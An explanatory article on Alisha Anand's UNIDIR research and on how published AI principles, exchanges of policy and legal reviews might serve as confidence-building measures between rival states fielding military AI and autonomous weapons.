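# Alisha Anand's work at UNIDIR and confidence-building measures for military AI

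## Alisha Anand, UNIDIR and the idea of confidence-building

Alisha Anand is a specialist in international security who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in the early 2020s. Much of her writing there compares the principles that different governments have adopted for military AI and the rules they have proposed for autonomous weapon systems. States dispute the exact definition, but these are roughly weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Her comparisons are relevant to an older diplomatic tool, the confidence-building measure (CBM). CBMs are steps, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of misreading one another, without necessarily limiting weapons.

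Anand worked in arms control before she turned to AI. According to the author notes in her publications, she first worked on non-proliferation and export controls, the rules meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from weapons programmes. She held posts at the Federation of Indian Chambers of Commerce & Industry, a business association, and at a defence think tank, the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, as well as in the division of India's foreign ministry that handles disarmament and international security. She has a bachelor's degree in politics and international studies from the University of Warwick and a master's in law and diplomacy from the Fletcher School at Tufts University, where she specialised in international security and international law. At UNIDIR, she was Programme Assistant in the Security and Technology Programme when she wrote *Life Sciences,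 International Security and Disarmament* (2020), then Research Assistant, and later an Associate Researcher. She had left by the time UNIDIR published the updated edition of *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), which she wrote with her colleague Ioana Puscas, as her author note there is in the past tense.

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, based in Geneva and dependent on voluntary contributions. Czechia, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft were funding its Security and Technology Programme when Anand's last papers came out. The institute produces research and brings people together, but it cannot negotiate for states or bind them. The programme brings people together mainly through a yearly conference, the Innovations Dialogue. According to UNIDIR (2026), the conference has run since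 2019 on subjects from deepfakes to quantum technology. Three of Anand's publications are reports on it.

### Three kinds of confidence-building measure

It helps to sort CBMs for military AI by what a government does. It can disclose information by publishing its doctrine, describing its forces or announcing an exercise in advance, which diplomats call a transparency measure. It can keep a channel of communication open, such as a direct line between two headquarters, so that officers can ask questions before they act on a suspicion. Or it can accept a limit on its activities, such as keeping certain units away from a border. None of these measures obliges a state to give up a weapon. Many CBMs also lack verification, meaning inspection or some other check that a state does what it has declared or agreed to do. CBMs are therefore easier to agree on than a disarmament treaty, but they are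 also easier to ignore.

In an invented case, two rival states, A and B, face each other across a river. A's army fields an AI system that searches drone footage and radar tracks and recommends targets to an artillery officer, who must approve each one. B's analysts cannot see that rule, but they can see that A's guns now need two minutes to turn on a new position instead of half an hour. B's commanders cannot tell whether A has let a machine decide when to fire, is getting ready to strike first, or has merely cut some delay out of its staff work, so they plan for the worst and put their own batteries on shorter notice. A's system detects the movement and recommends more targets. Both states are now closer to firing, though neither government has decided on anything hostile.

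Speakers at the 2022 Innovations Dialogue raised the dangers in this story. In *AI Disruption, Peace & Security*, the report of that event, Anand and He (2023) record the warning that faster military decisions could lead to miscalculation and inadvertent escalation. They also record the point, made about nuclear forces but applicable to artillery, that surveillance that makes one state feel safer may unsettle its rival.

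Disclosure affects B's first guess about what A is doing. A publishes its rule that an officer approves every strike, explains in general terms what the system does, and tells B the dates of the exercise in which the army will test it. If B sees guns moving fast on one of those days, it has a harmless explanation. But B still has to take A's word for the rule, and may learn little from it even if it is accurate. Anand and He describe automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output even when contrary evidence is available. An officer with two minutes and a long list of targets may simply approve the list.

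Published rules also don't help when A's system mistakes a column of B's lorries for rocket launchers and A's guns turn to target it. Such errors depend partly on design. Anand and He give the example of a weapon that has to tell combatants from civilians. Unless it is perfectly accurate, it may not be able to eliminate both the error of mistaking civilians for combatants and the error of missing combatants, so somebody has to choose which matters more. Similarly, if A's engineers have set their system to miss as few launchers as possible, it will mistake more lorries for launchers. B then needs a number to call and someone at the other end with the authority to hold fire while the two sides check. The line has to be quick, because a five-minute call is little use against a two-minute cycle, and the officers have to be sure who is speaking.

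A limit on where systems are deployed prevents the situation that leads to the mistake. Suppose both states agree to keep target-recommending systems thirty kilometres back from the river. Lorries near the bank should then no longer set off this kind of alarm. If B does find such a system inside the zone, the broken promise is better evidence of A's intent than a fast gun. But A gives up some of the advantage for which it built the system. B also has to trust that the software is absent, which is harder to observe from across a river than the absence of artillery.

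### Anand's publications and the views in them

Anand is credited on at least six UNIDIR publications, two of which concern biology. In the report of the 2020 Innovations Dialogue, which she wrote alone, she said that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, would benefit from a collective process for reviewing new science, a job then left to individual states. For *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) invited all 183 parties to the convention to answer a survey on the idea. Forty-two did, and 39 of those supported a systematic review. They agreed less on who should take part, with 23 favouring limited participation and 12 favouring some form of open participation.

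The three researchers warn that these replies are not a statistically significant sample of all 183 parties, and governments that already liked the idea may well have been more willing to reply. Even so, the split is instructive for CBMs, because the proposed body would mainly have given states a shared technical understanding of what biology now makes possible, and they already disagreed over who should take part.

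The other four publications deal with AI. *The 2021 Innovations Dialogue Conference Report* (Anand and Bianco, 2021) summarises a conference on deepfakes, which are video, audio, images or text made or altered with deep learning (the training of large neural networks on examples) in order to deceive. Twenty speakers and nearly 1,000 participants discussed how deepfakes could erode trust between states and what technical and political responses there might be. In the invented case, a forged voice on the line between A and B would be one example.

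Anand's paper with Puscas first appeared in July 2022. It began as a background document for a round table that UNIDIR held that May, sponsored by New Zealand and Switzerland, for states taking part in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE considers proposals on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It is open to all parties to that treaty and works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Several governments had submitted proposals that varied considerably in length and ambition. Anand and Puscas sorted the text of each proposal under eleven themes, from international humanitarian law to risk mitigation, and compared the wording to find common ground and open disagreements. The 2023 edition added five further submissions, including papers from China and Russia.

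*Towards Responsible AI in Defence* (Anand and Deng, 2023) compares the AI principles that states have adopted. These are published statements of what AI systems should meet, such as requirements for safety or human oversight. Anand's conference report with Wenting He, from the same year, draws on 26 speakers and covers more topics, including military operations, cyber security, nuclear risk and peacebuilding.

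Most of this writing reports what other people think. The opinions in the conference reports come largely from the speakers. Anand and Puscas call their analysis "descriptive in nature" and say they do not judge any of the proposals. So when Anand describes a plan for a new treaty, or for a voluntary exchange of national policies, she is not endorsing it. The brief with Deng contains more of the pair's own work, because they had to draw up a common list of principles before they could compare anything. All six publications carry UNIDIR's usual notice that the views are the authors' and not necessarily those of the United Nations, the institute or its sponsors.

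The same caution applies to a panel on "Uses of AI in Military Operations" that Anand moderated at the Innovations Dialogue in New York on 20 October 2022. UNIDIR streamed the event and has the recording on its YouTube channel, but the written report attributes the panel's views to the four speakers and none to her. No other public appearance, recorded talk or commentary by her on AI has turned up.

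The panel's stated aim was to look past autonomous weapons, on which multilateral talks had concentrated, to AI that aids human decisions in command and control, intelligence and planning. This is close to the invented case, since a system that recommends targets to an officer is such an aid. Margarita Konaev of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, said that armed forces want speed, coordination, precision and the ability to survive in hostile surroundings from AI. She noted that military uses were still rudimentary and small in scale at the time. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that buying and deploying a military technology typically takes ten to fifteen years, while AI advances yearly and sometimes monthly. This makes disclosure between states harder, because the description A gives B when A orders a system may no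 longer fit the software that A's army ends up using.

Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory argued that training a system towards one objective means not training it towards another, and that governments should first ask whether a problem needs AI at all ("not every nail needs an AI-enabled hammer"). Kate Devitt of Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems research centre wanted civilian and military rules to be consistent, since the same companies build AI for the public and for armies. These are mostly matters for governments to handle domestically. The next panel, on cyber, biological and nuclear risks, made similar recommendations, such as human control over AI-enabled systems, careful testing and oversight of sensitive knowledge, but did not recommend a telephone line between rival commanders.

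None of Anand's six publications is devoted to CBMs. Puscas wrote UNIDIR's papers on CBMs for AI and opened the institute's project on them with *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The project was to map the technology's risks first and then explore possible measures with governments and other parties. Puscas and Anand wrote together on autonomous weapons, but the arguments in the CBM papers are Puscas's own. Anand and Nagaich (2026), on responsible military AI, is by a different Anand, retired Major General Pawan Anand, and Colonel Ashish Nagaich.

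Anand comes closest to a confidence-building purpose of her own in her brief with Deng. One of the three aims of the project behind it is to help "increase transparency and foster trust among states" and others who build or use AI. The other two are to encourage states to adopt and apply tools for responsible AI, and to build a shared understanding that might feed into international rules. Anand and Deng say that mapping and comparing national principles could increase trust. This would work through disclosure. A government would publish what it expects of its AI systems, and a third party would compare the text with those of other governments, so that a rival could see where they agree and where one of them has left something out.

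## Publishing and comparing national AI principles

Governments that publish AI principles often use different words for much the same idea. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared several military texts and found that the United States wants AI to be "traceable", the United Kingdom lists "understanding" and NATO asks for "explainability and traceability". All three want the people who use or check a system to be able to find out how it works. An official reading a rival's list could mistake different wording for a different policy, or overlook a real disagreement behind a shared word.

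Anand and Deng put states' published AI principles into common terms, as part of a project meant to "foster trust among states". Their comparison requires little from those states, because the principles are already public and no state has to describe a weapon.

### How Anand and Deng built the comparison

Anand and Deng began with international organisations, because a text that many governments have adopted together is the clearest evidence of a shared understanding. They found eleven sets of principles, from bodies including the World Health Organization and the International Finance Corporation. One of the eleven, the Rome Call for AI Ethics, is only loosely intergovernmental, as its backers include Microsoft and IBM. Only NATO's principles and the GGE's guiding principles on autonomous weapons dealt specifically with defence. Anand and Deng drew up a first list of 18 principles from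 all eleven sets.

Anand and Deng then searched for principles adopted by each of the 193 member states of the United Nations and found 26 states that had them. They added four principles that were more prominent among states than among organisations: international cooperation, a risk-based approach, human autonomy and a rule that AI should not harm. They made proportionality part of compliance with law, where most states had discussed it. Reliability had three meanings, so they split it into three principles: resilience (testing a system so that it works as intended), redundancy (being able to carry on without it) and data quality (training it on good data). They also divided sustainability into four. The resulting taxonomy, or common list, has 26 principles, which matches the number of states only by coincidence.

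Each principle has a short definition that covers only what its adopters have in common, which Anand and Deng call the "lowest common denominator". They checked every state's text against the list, and counted a principle whether the state set it out separately or only implied it while explaining another. Identifying implied principles takes some judgement, so other researchers might have counted a few differently.

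Anand and Deng found that only two of the 26 states, the United States and the United Kingdom, had principles specifically for defence. Since two texts are too few to compare, they also accepted general national principles unless the state had ruled out military use. They argue that guidance for one sector may well be relevant in another because AI is a general-purpose technology, and that armed forces work with the civilian companies for which many of these principles were intended.

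Anand and Deng acknowledge that some principles may not apply in defence or may apply differently. For example, nine states hold that AI systems should not be developed with the aim of harming or deceiving people, which would be hard to apply to a guided missile. Twenty-one states want everyone to have access to the benefits of AI, but it is unclear what that would mean for an artillery unit.

The rule on military use also had an odd effect on two of the most important military powers, China and Russia. The comparison includes China on the basis of its national governance principles and two other texts. None of these is specific to defence, but texts that did not mention the armed forces could still be counted. Russia is left out because its code of ethics expressly excludes military applications. Anand and Deng studied the Russian code when they drew up the taxonomy, and leaving it out of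 the count was consistent with their rule. The comparison therefore gives NATO officials no information about what Russia expects of its military AI.

France, Australia and Canada had no defence principles, but had produced other documents on military AI, such as road maps, guidelines on ethical risk and assessment frameworks. Anand and Deng were matching principles one to one, and there is no straightforward way to match a principle with an assessment procedure, so they left these documents for the project's second phase. Australia and Canada are still among the 26 because of their civilian principles. The 26 also include Malta and Uruguay but not France, although the French defence ministry had published a report on military AI in 2019. Inclusion in the count is therefore a poor guide to how much a government has disclosed about its armed forces.

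Anand and Deng also caution that they relied on desk research and may have missed some principles, for instance because of translation. They missed at least one set, the four "preliminary" principles that Singapore's defence ministry established in 2021. Liivoja lists these principles and cites a speech that the defence minister gave at a technology summit. Singapore is among the 26 states only because of its civilian framework. At least three states therefore had defence principles when the brief came out.

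### What the states agree on

Anand and Deng's full count is as follows.

| Number of states (of 26) | Principles |
|---|---|
| 25 | Impartiality |
| 21 | Explainability; inclusiveness |
| 20 | Safety |
| 19 | Human oversight, judgement or control; security |
| 18 | Compliance with law; responsibility; social benefit |
| 17 | Accountability; information sharing; privacy; traceability |
| 16 | Data protection |
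| 12 | Human dignity; resilience |
| 11 | Risk-based approach |
| 10 | Economic benefit; human autonomy |
| 9 | Data quality; environmental friendliness; public engagement; should not harm |
| 6 | Education |
| 5 | International cooperation |
| 2 | Redundancy |

Nearly all the states want AI systems to be free of unintended bias (impartiality), and most want users to be able to understand a system's output (explainability). The two least common principles, international cooperation and redundancy, would interest a rival more. Anand and Deng define international cooperation as working together to avoid a "malicious arms race" and to promote safety regulations, which is closer to confidence-building than anything else on the list. Redundancy matters because an army that cannot operate without its AI may feel pressure to act early in a crisis, before an opponent can disable the AI. Most of the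 texts are civilian, and their drafters had little reason to think about a headquarters losing its software in a war, so the low counts don't show that the other states reject these ideas.

In the taxonomy, "information sharing" means telling people when an AI system makes or assists a decision, or when it collects their data. A hospital does this when it tells a patient that software helped to read a scan. Seventeen states have adopted the principle, but it does not commit them to sharing information with other states, so the label is misleading for readers interested in CBMs.

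Explainability and traceability also concern users and auditors. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes this "internal transparency" from "external transparency", openness towards other states, and considers armed forces much more likely to accept the internal kind. For example, a US-led political declaration of 2023 calls for states to develop military AI with methods and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Marijan notes that too much openness about how a system works could show an adversary how to corrupt its data or interfere with its operation. A state could therefore adopt every transparency principle in the taxonomy without becoming more open towards other states.

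The list doesn't include predictability because the taxonomy was built from adopted texts, and nobody has adopted predictability as a principle. It is arguably what a neighbour most wants from a military system, and Liivoja observes that delegates in the GGE often bring it up. But none of the military texts in his comparison has it as a separate principle either.

Of the 26 states, twelve belong to the UN's Western European and Others Group, which has 28 members by Anand and Deng's count, and eleven belong to the 55-member Asia-Pacific Group. Two are among the 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean, and one, Ukraine, is among the 23 in Eastern Europe. None of the 54 African states is included. Anand and Deng compared only the first two groups and called that comparison preliminary.

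Impartiality, inclusiveness and safety are among the five most common principles in both the Western and Asia-Pacific groups. The Western top five also includes explainability (ten of twelve states) and compliance with law (eight), while the Asia-Pacific one includes social benefit (nine of eleven) and a risk-based approach (eight). Compliance with law was still about as common in the Asia-Pacific Group as in the Western one. Eighteen states adopted it, so if eight were Western, at least seven of the other ten must have been in the Asia-Pacific Group. The risk-based approach is more likely to reflect a real difference, since eight of the eleven states that adopted it were in Asia and the Pacific. Small gaps mean little because the data are inconsistent. The regional figures for impartiality allow for at most 24 states, but the overall table has 25.

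### What a rival learns from a promise of human oversight

Suppose state A uses an AI system to recommend targets to its artillery officers, and adopts the most relevant principle in the taxonomy. Its defence ministry announces that people will exercise "appropriate levels of oversight, judgement or control" over AI and will be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. Neighbouring state B reads the announcement.

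B learns that A's government has publicly accepted a standard, and that A's parliament, allies and press can now hold the ministry to it. B's diplomats can also ask about the promise at the next meeting, for example which systems it covers. If B has published a similar principle, the two sides share some vocabulary for that conversation. If a later government in A deletes the sentence, B will have some warning that the policy may be changing.

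But B does not learn how A's guns will behave. Human oversight can mean that an officer studies each target before approving it. On a generous reading, it can also mean that an officer approves forty targets with one click, or that a commander sets an area and a time limit and then watches the screen. The ministry could call any of these "appropriate". B would also want to know how long the officer has to decide, what the officer sees besides the machine's recommendation, and whether the rule still holds once A's own guns are under fire. In a comparison like Anand and Deng's, A and B would both count as having adopted human oversight, even if only B required an officer to study every target.

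The wording of real commitments is similarly open to interpretation. The United States promises "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and Liivoja finds that such phrases "seem to raise as many questions as they answer". After a decade of debate on autonomous weapons, states broadly agree that people must be involved, but have struggled to specify when, how closely and in what way. Liivoja suspects that no general statement could be more specific and still be valid for every AI system.

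If that is right, B needs documents that are closer to actual use. The United Kingdom has published one, the 2024 directive JSP 936. According to Liivoja, it requires an assessment of how an AI system could affect both the people who interact with it and others, including the targets of military action. B could ask A for something similar, or for an account of how A checks that a new weapon is lawful. B would still have to take the answer largely on trust, because software is hard to inspect from outside.

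A's published text may not be the whole policy. In UNIDIR's *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024), Yasmin Afina advises governments to consider publishing one version of their strategy and keeping a more comprehensive one classified. This is sensible advice for a defence ministry, and it may persuade some governments to publish when they would otherwise release nothing. But a careful reader in B has to consider that A may also have a classified version.

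### Principles and practice

The United States was one of the two states that Anand and Deng credited with defence principles, so its record is a fair test of how much such principles reveal. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, reported that Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that this finding came from officials themselves. The projects the auditors surveyed included systems for recognising targets and for defeating camouflage.

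A rival who had read only the guidelines would have been misled to some extent. But the rival can also read press coverage of the audit, and will learn more about American practice from it than from the principles. Where public audits exist, they may be a better source of external transparency than AI principles, but a government that doesn't let its auditors publish such findings offers no equivalent.

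Published positions also change when governments do. Defense One (2026) reported in January that a new US military AI strategy had a section on "responsible AI" with the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a study of six states' policies that UNIDIR commissioned from student researchers, describes a wider American shift away from multilateral commitments. The Biden administration launched the 2023 political declaration. Under Trump, the United States declined to sign the outcome document of the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), one of a series of international meetings that began in 2023.

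China did not sign it either. Horowitz and Kahn point out in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about sixty countries endorsed the documents from each of the two earlier summits, but only 35 endorsed this one. They attribute the drop mainly to worsening relations between governments, especially between the United States and Europe. The same document can thus attract fewer public commitments when mistrust is growing, which is when a CBM would be most useful.

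### What followed the brief

Anand and Deng planned a second phase of interviews and workshops to find out how armed forces apply responsible-AI tools in practice, what new structures they need to do so, and how they make sure that civilian suppliers meet the same standards. No report from that phase has been found.

The nearest successor is Afina's set of draft guidelines, which draws on existing national strategies and on four focus groups with officials from all five UN regional groups. The guidelines cover many of the topics planned for the second phase, from testing to procurement, and Afina argues that the clarity a national strategy gives other states "serves as a confidence-building measure". However, they advise governments on what to consider when writing a strategy, whereas Anand and Deng had wanted to know what armed forces do with the principles they already have. UNIDIR (2026)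 still described the guidelines as a draft in June 2026.

UNIDIR launched the other planned tool, the AI Policy Portal, in May 2023, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Portal* (2023). Anand and Deng had expected to refine their taxonomy with data from the portal, and described its purpose as supporting "transparency, information sharing and confidence-building" in AI. UNIDIR's *Policy portals* explains that it now has profiles for all 193 UN member states and for various intergovernmental organisations and other initiatives. The profiles link to strategy documents and list the agencies responsible for AI and any agreements on cooperation. Users can compare states directly.

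The portal addresses some weaknesses of the 2023 brief. It is available in all official UN languages, and governments can submit material themselves, so it depends less on what a researcher finds. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Portal* (2024), a factsheet, lists Russia, the United Kingdom, Germany and others as supporters of the programme that runs the portal. Rivals may more readily accept a comparison as neutral if both sides help to pay for it. However, the portal covers AI policy in general, and a state has a profile whether or not it has a policy on military AI. The data come from official sources and voluntary submissions, so a government can keep something out of its profile by not publishing it.

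The number of states with a defence AI policy depends on what counts as one. In 2024, Afina found that only a handful of national AI strategies had a section on security and defence. After five regional consultations with states in 2025, Afina reported significant progress in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) but gave no total. Participants mentioned strategies from Egypt, Ghana and Kenya, among others. This is a change from 2023, when Anand and Deng found no African state with AI principles, but some of the strategies mentioned are general ones that may merely be applicable to the armed forces.

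Two online trackers have a wider scope. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has a map comparing defence AI frameworks in 45 countries. MacKenzie, in *ARI releases new map tool to track global AI defense policies*, describes a sharp rise in activity over two years, but says much of what exists is non-binding guidance or political signalling. The *Global Military AI Tracker* records which countries have a strategy or policy, but its definition is very broad and includes national AI strategies with security implications and even institutions that signal some defence-related AI activity.

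Anand and Deng's count of two states included only principles written for defence, so it cannot be compared with either tracker. On that narrower measure, the growth may have been much smaller. In May 2025, Liivoja listed the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore as the more prominent national examples, and all three had adopted their principles by 2022.

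## Exchanging policies and practices on autonomous weapons

A rival can learn little from a state's published AI principles about how that state handles any particular weapon. In the GGE, several governments have suggested that states also exchange more practical information, such as the policies they give their armed forces, their experience of applying those policies, or how their lawyers review new weapons. Anand and Puscas recorded these suggestions in their comparison of proposals on autonomous weapons. CBMs are not among their eleven themes, so the relevant passages appear under regulation, legal reviews and risk mitigation.

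### Ten proposals from 38 governments

In the 2022 edition, Anand and Puscas compared six proposals under ten themes. An annex gives the wording of every proposal on each theme, so readers can check the comparison.

The 2023 update covers ten proposals. Of the five new papers, one by Chile and Mexico replaced an earlier text they had written with Brazil. The eleventh theme, the potential benefits of autonomy in weapons, draws only on the new papers from China and Russia.

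Anand and Puscas decline to judge the proposals, so they leave some sharp disagreements unresolved. They report Russia's argument that autonomous weapons may spare civilians because they don't act out of panic or revenge, and the doubts of Chile and Mexico that such weapons can comply with the law in the confusion of war.

Comparing documents can also give a false impression of how many governments are behind them. Twenty-three governments signed the "Signpost Paper", a list of considerations for the GGE's future work. Ten of them also sponsored the "Roadmap" towards a new treaty, eight submitted a draft treaty called "Protocol VI", and two, Chile and Mexico, wrote their own treaty outline. These four proposals have 43 signatures in total, from only 23 governments. The other six proposals came from fifteen governments, including the United States, China and Russia.

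### What states offered to exchange

Eight of the ten proposals include some kind of exchange between states, by Anand and Puscas's account.

| Sponsors | What states would exchange | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost Paper (23 governments) and Roadmap (ten of the same) | National policies and standards, guidance on good practice | No |
| United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | National policies and experience of applying rules and good practice | No |
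| France and Germany | Information and good practice on legal reviews | No |
| China | Case studies, scenario workshops and exchanges of practice on reducing risk | No |
| Russia | CBMs, without further detail | No |
| Chile and Mexico | Best practices, in addition to binding rules | No |
| Protocol VI (eight governments) | Annual reports on compliance, consultations at a yearly conference | Yes |
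| Protocol VI | Good practice in reviewing weapons | No |

Russia's entry is the vaguest. It mentions CBMs as one way to improve collective security, but Anand and Puscas record no specific measure that Russia would take.

China's workshops would probably reveal more than an exchange of documents would. Suppose A and B, the rival states in the invented case, send officers to a workshop where both sides work through what to do if a weapon loses its radio link while searching for targets near a village. A's officers explain when their procedures require them to call the weapon off beforehand, and who decides. B learns something about A's habits without A giving away any technical data. The officers may recite the official answer, but that is harder to do through an afternoon of follow-up questions than in a two-page statement.

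Protocol VI is the only one of the ten that would oblige states to report to each other. Each party would send a yearly report on its compliance to the Implementation Support Unit, the CCW's secretariat, and the unit would pass it to the other parties before their annual conference. The parties would also promise to consult each other on how the treaty was working.

If sharing is voluntary and A sends nothing, B can't tell whether A is hiding something or its defence ministry is short of staff. If A must report every year, a missing report is a breach that B can raise at the conference. B can also compare each report with the previous year's. But A still writes its own report, and none of the seven articles that Anand and Puscas list in the draft concerns inspection. The protocol would also bind only the states that joined it.

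Any exchange also depends on how states define autonomous weapons. Russia defines an autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned system that works without any involvement of an operator, and expressly excludes drones and existing highly automated systems. The US-led group has a wider understanding that includes weapons that select and engage targets the operator did not specifically identify before activation. Under its own definition, Russia could file a truthful report that left out the drones its neighbours were worried about.

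### Whether exchange can replace common rules

The parties in the comparison disagree about whether voluntary exchange is enough, though none objects to the exchange itself. The Roadmap and Signpost sponsors say that sharing policies, standards and good practice can build confidence, but that such measures "complement, but are not a replacement for" international rules.

Chile and Mexico give the fullest reason. The law of war requires someone to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. They say the law's drafters assumed that a person would make these judgements when force was applied. An autonomous weapon may strike hours after the last human decision. If this leaves a gap in the law, states cannot close it by telling each other how they apply the law.

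Their second objection is that national measures will diverge, leaving no international benchmark. For example, state A may let its weapons search for targets for an hour along one stretch of river, while state B allows a day and an area ten times as large. Both publish their limits honestly. A now knows that B's policy is looser and may well be more worried than before, but it has no agreed standard to which it can hold B.

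The US-led group starts from existing law, which already prohibits the use of a weapon that cannot comply with it. All ten proposals agree on that prohibition. The group holds that armed forces mainly need practical guidance on testing, training and supervision, which each state can implement through its own system without waiting for a treaty. It would keep the guidance under review and develop it by consensus. The United Kingdom separately proposed a non-binding manual on how the law applies at each stage of a weapon's life. The manual would partly answer the objection about drift, because states could compare their practices with a single text.

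China argues that general restrictions on autonomy could weaken legitimate defence, because a weapon that performs some steps of an attack by itself isn't necessarily indiscriminate. It wants each state to choose its own measures for "acceptable" weapons, those that stay under human control. But it also supports a binding ban on "unacceptable" weapons, which it describes by five characteristics: they are lethal, act without any human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill regardless of circumstances and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five, so if a weapon must have all of them to be banned, the ban would cover very little that an army might buy and leave almost everything else to national measures.

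National discretion has a weakness from a rival's point of view, because the government that decides whether its weapons are under adequate control also wants to use them. It can change its policy, or stop sharing it, without breaking a promise. A treaty would make both harder but would not remove national discretion. For example, all the proposals that discuss legal reviews, including those for a treaty, have states carry them out at national level.

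Chile and Mexico have the stronger argument on common standards, because an exchange is much more useful when both sides measure themselves against the same rule. This does not justify delaying exchanges until a treaty exists, and Chile and Mexico do not ask for a delay. They signed the Signpost Paper and include exchanges of best practice in their own proposal. They see a political danger that governments could present the exchange as the result of the talks and do nothing further.

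### Following one legal review

Legal reviews, in which a state checks whether it can use a new weapon lawfully, are a good test of how much an exchange could reveal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to conduct these reviews. The United States is not a party, and the US-led group refers more generally to obligations under international law.

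In the invented case, A's target-recommending system would fall outside the talks because an officer approves every strike. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a draft that the group's chair revised from session to session, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Suppose A also buys a drone that circles over an area, recognises radar vehicles with an image classifier trained by machine learning, and dives on them without human approval.

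A's reviewers need to know what the drone is for, how it performs and what effects it will have. Their file would contain the manufacturer's specifications and the test results, including how often the classifier mistook a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle and in what light and terrain. The reviewers might conclude that A may lawfully use the drone only under certain conditions, such as away from towns and for no more than an hour at a time.

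Machine learning makes the file go out of date. If engineers retrain the classifier on pictures from the first weeks of a war, it may recognise camouflaged radars better but lorries worse. The United Kingdom asked in its proposal whether machine learning requires a second review and authorisation. Under the December 2025 version of the rolling text, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. A would decide whether retraining the classifier had such an impact.

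In the same draft, the GGE on LAWS encourages states to voluntarily exchange "relevant practices" on legal reviews. This seems to mean sharing the review procedure rather than the file from a particular review. A could tell B which office conducts its reviews, when lawyers become involved in a purchase, whether engineers take part, what tests they require and which software changes lead to a new review. Knowing which changes lead to a new review may be the most useful. If A reviews the drone again after every retraining, its assurance is reasonably fresh, but if it does so only when it adds a new type of target, the assurance could be years old and refer to software that behaved quite differently.

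A could go further and give B a summary of the result, including the limits on area and time. It would probably not hand over the test data, because if B knew that the classifier often failed in fog or missed radars parked beside lorries, it would know how to hide its radars. The manufacturer may also regard the training data and the model as trade secrets. The draft allows for both kinds of secrecy by having states bear in mind national security and "commercial restrictions on proprietary information" when they exchange practices.

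B can check some of what it receives. It can see whether A has published a directive setting up the review office, and can ask A's lawyers detailed questions to test how well they know the procedure. If A has declared a limit of one hour and B's radar follows one of the drones for three, B has caught A breaking its own rule. But B cannot tell whether A ever reviewed this particular drone, what the tests showed, or whether the software now in use is the version the lawyers approved.

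Exchanges about legal reviews can reassure B that A is careful with its weapons, but even a complete and honest file would give B little evidence about its main worry, which is whether A intends to attack. A review establishes whether A can use the drone lawfully. An accurate drone that destroys only military radars should pass easily, and A would also want such a drone for the opening hour of a surprise attack.

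Exchanging policies and practices may do more good between states that are not rivals. Another government could tell a small defence ministry buying its first autonomous weapon which tests to ask for, and secrecy would get in the way less often.

### What became of the proposals

Since 2024, the GGE's mandate has been to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and produced the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

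By December 2025, the draft text included little of the exchange proposed in 2022. Its clause on legal reviews is close to what France and Germany had suggested, but it does not mention confidence-building measures, scenario workshops or annual reports to other states. It requires states to have effective mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war, but these are internal, so other states would not necessarily hear about an incident.

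The December wording was provisional, and the group changed parts of the draft at its last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on 3 September, records some of the bargaining. The chair had deleted a paragraph because some delegations thought that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria's delegate regretted the loss of the paragraph, which had dealt with manufacturing among other things. Switzerland's delegate called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis" for going further, and Armenia's delegate was glad that it still included legal reviews. The clause on exchanging practices may have changed before the group finished.

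The group adopted a text. On 5 September, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

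The CCW's review conference in Geneva in November was to decide on negotiations. Seven countries from several regions had asked for a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes a slower plan by Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years. In 2021, France and Germany had proposed a framework for states to implement nationally. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, they were now among 50 states calling for a negotiating mandate, while the United States still largely preferred to leave controls to each state.

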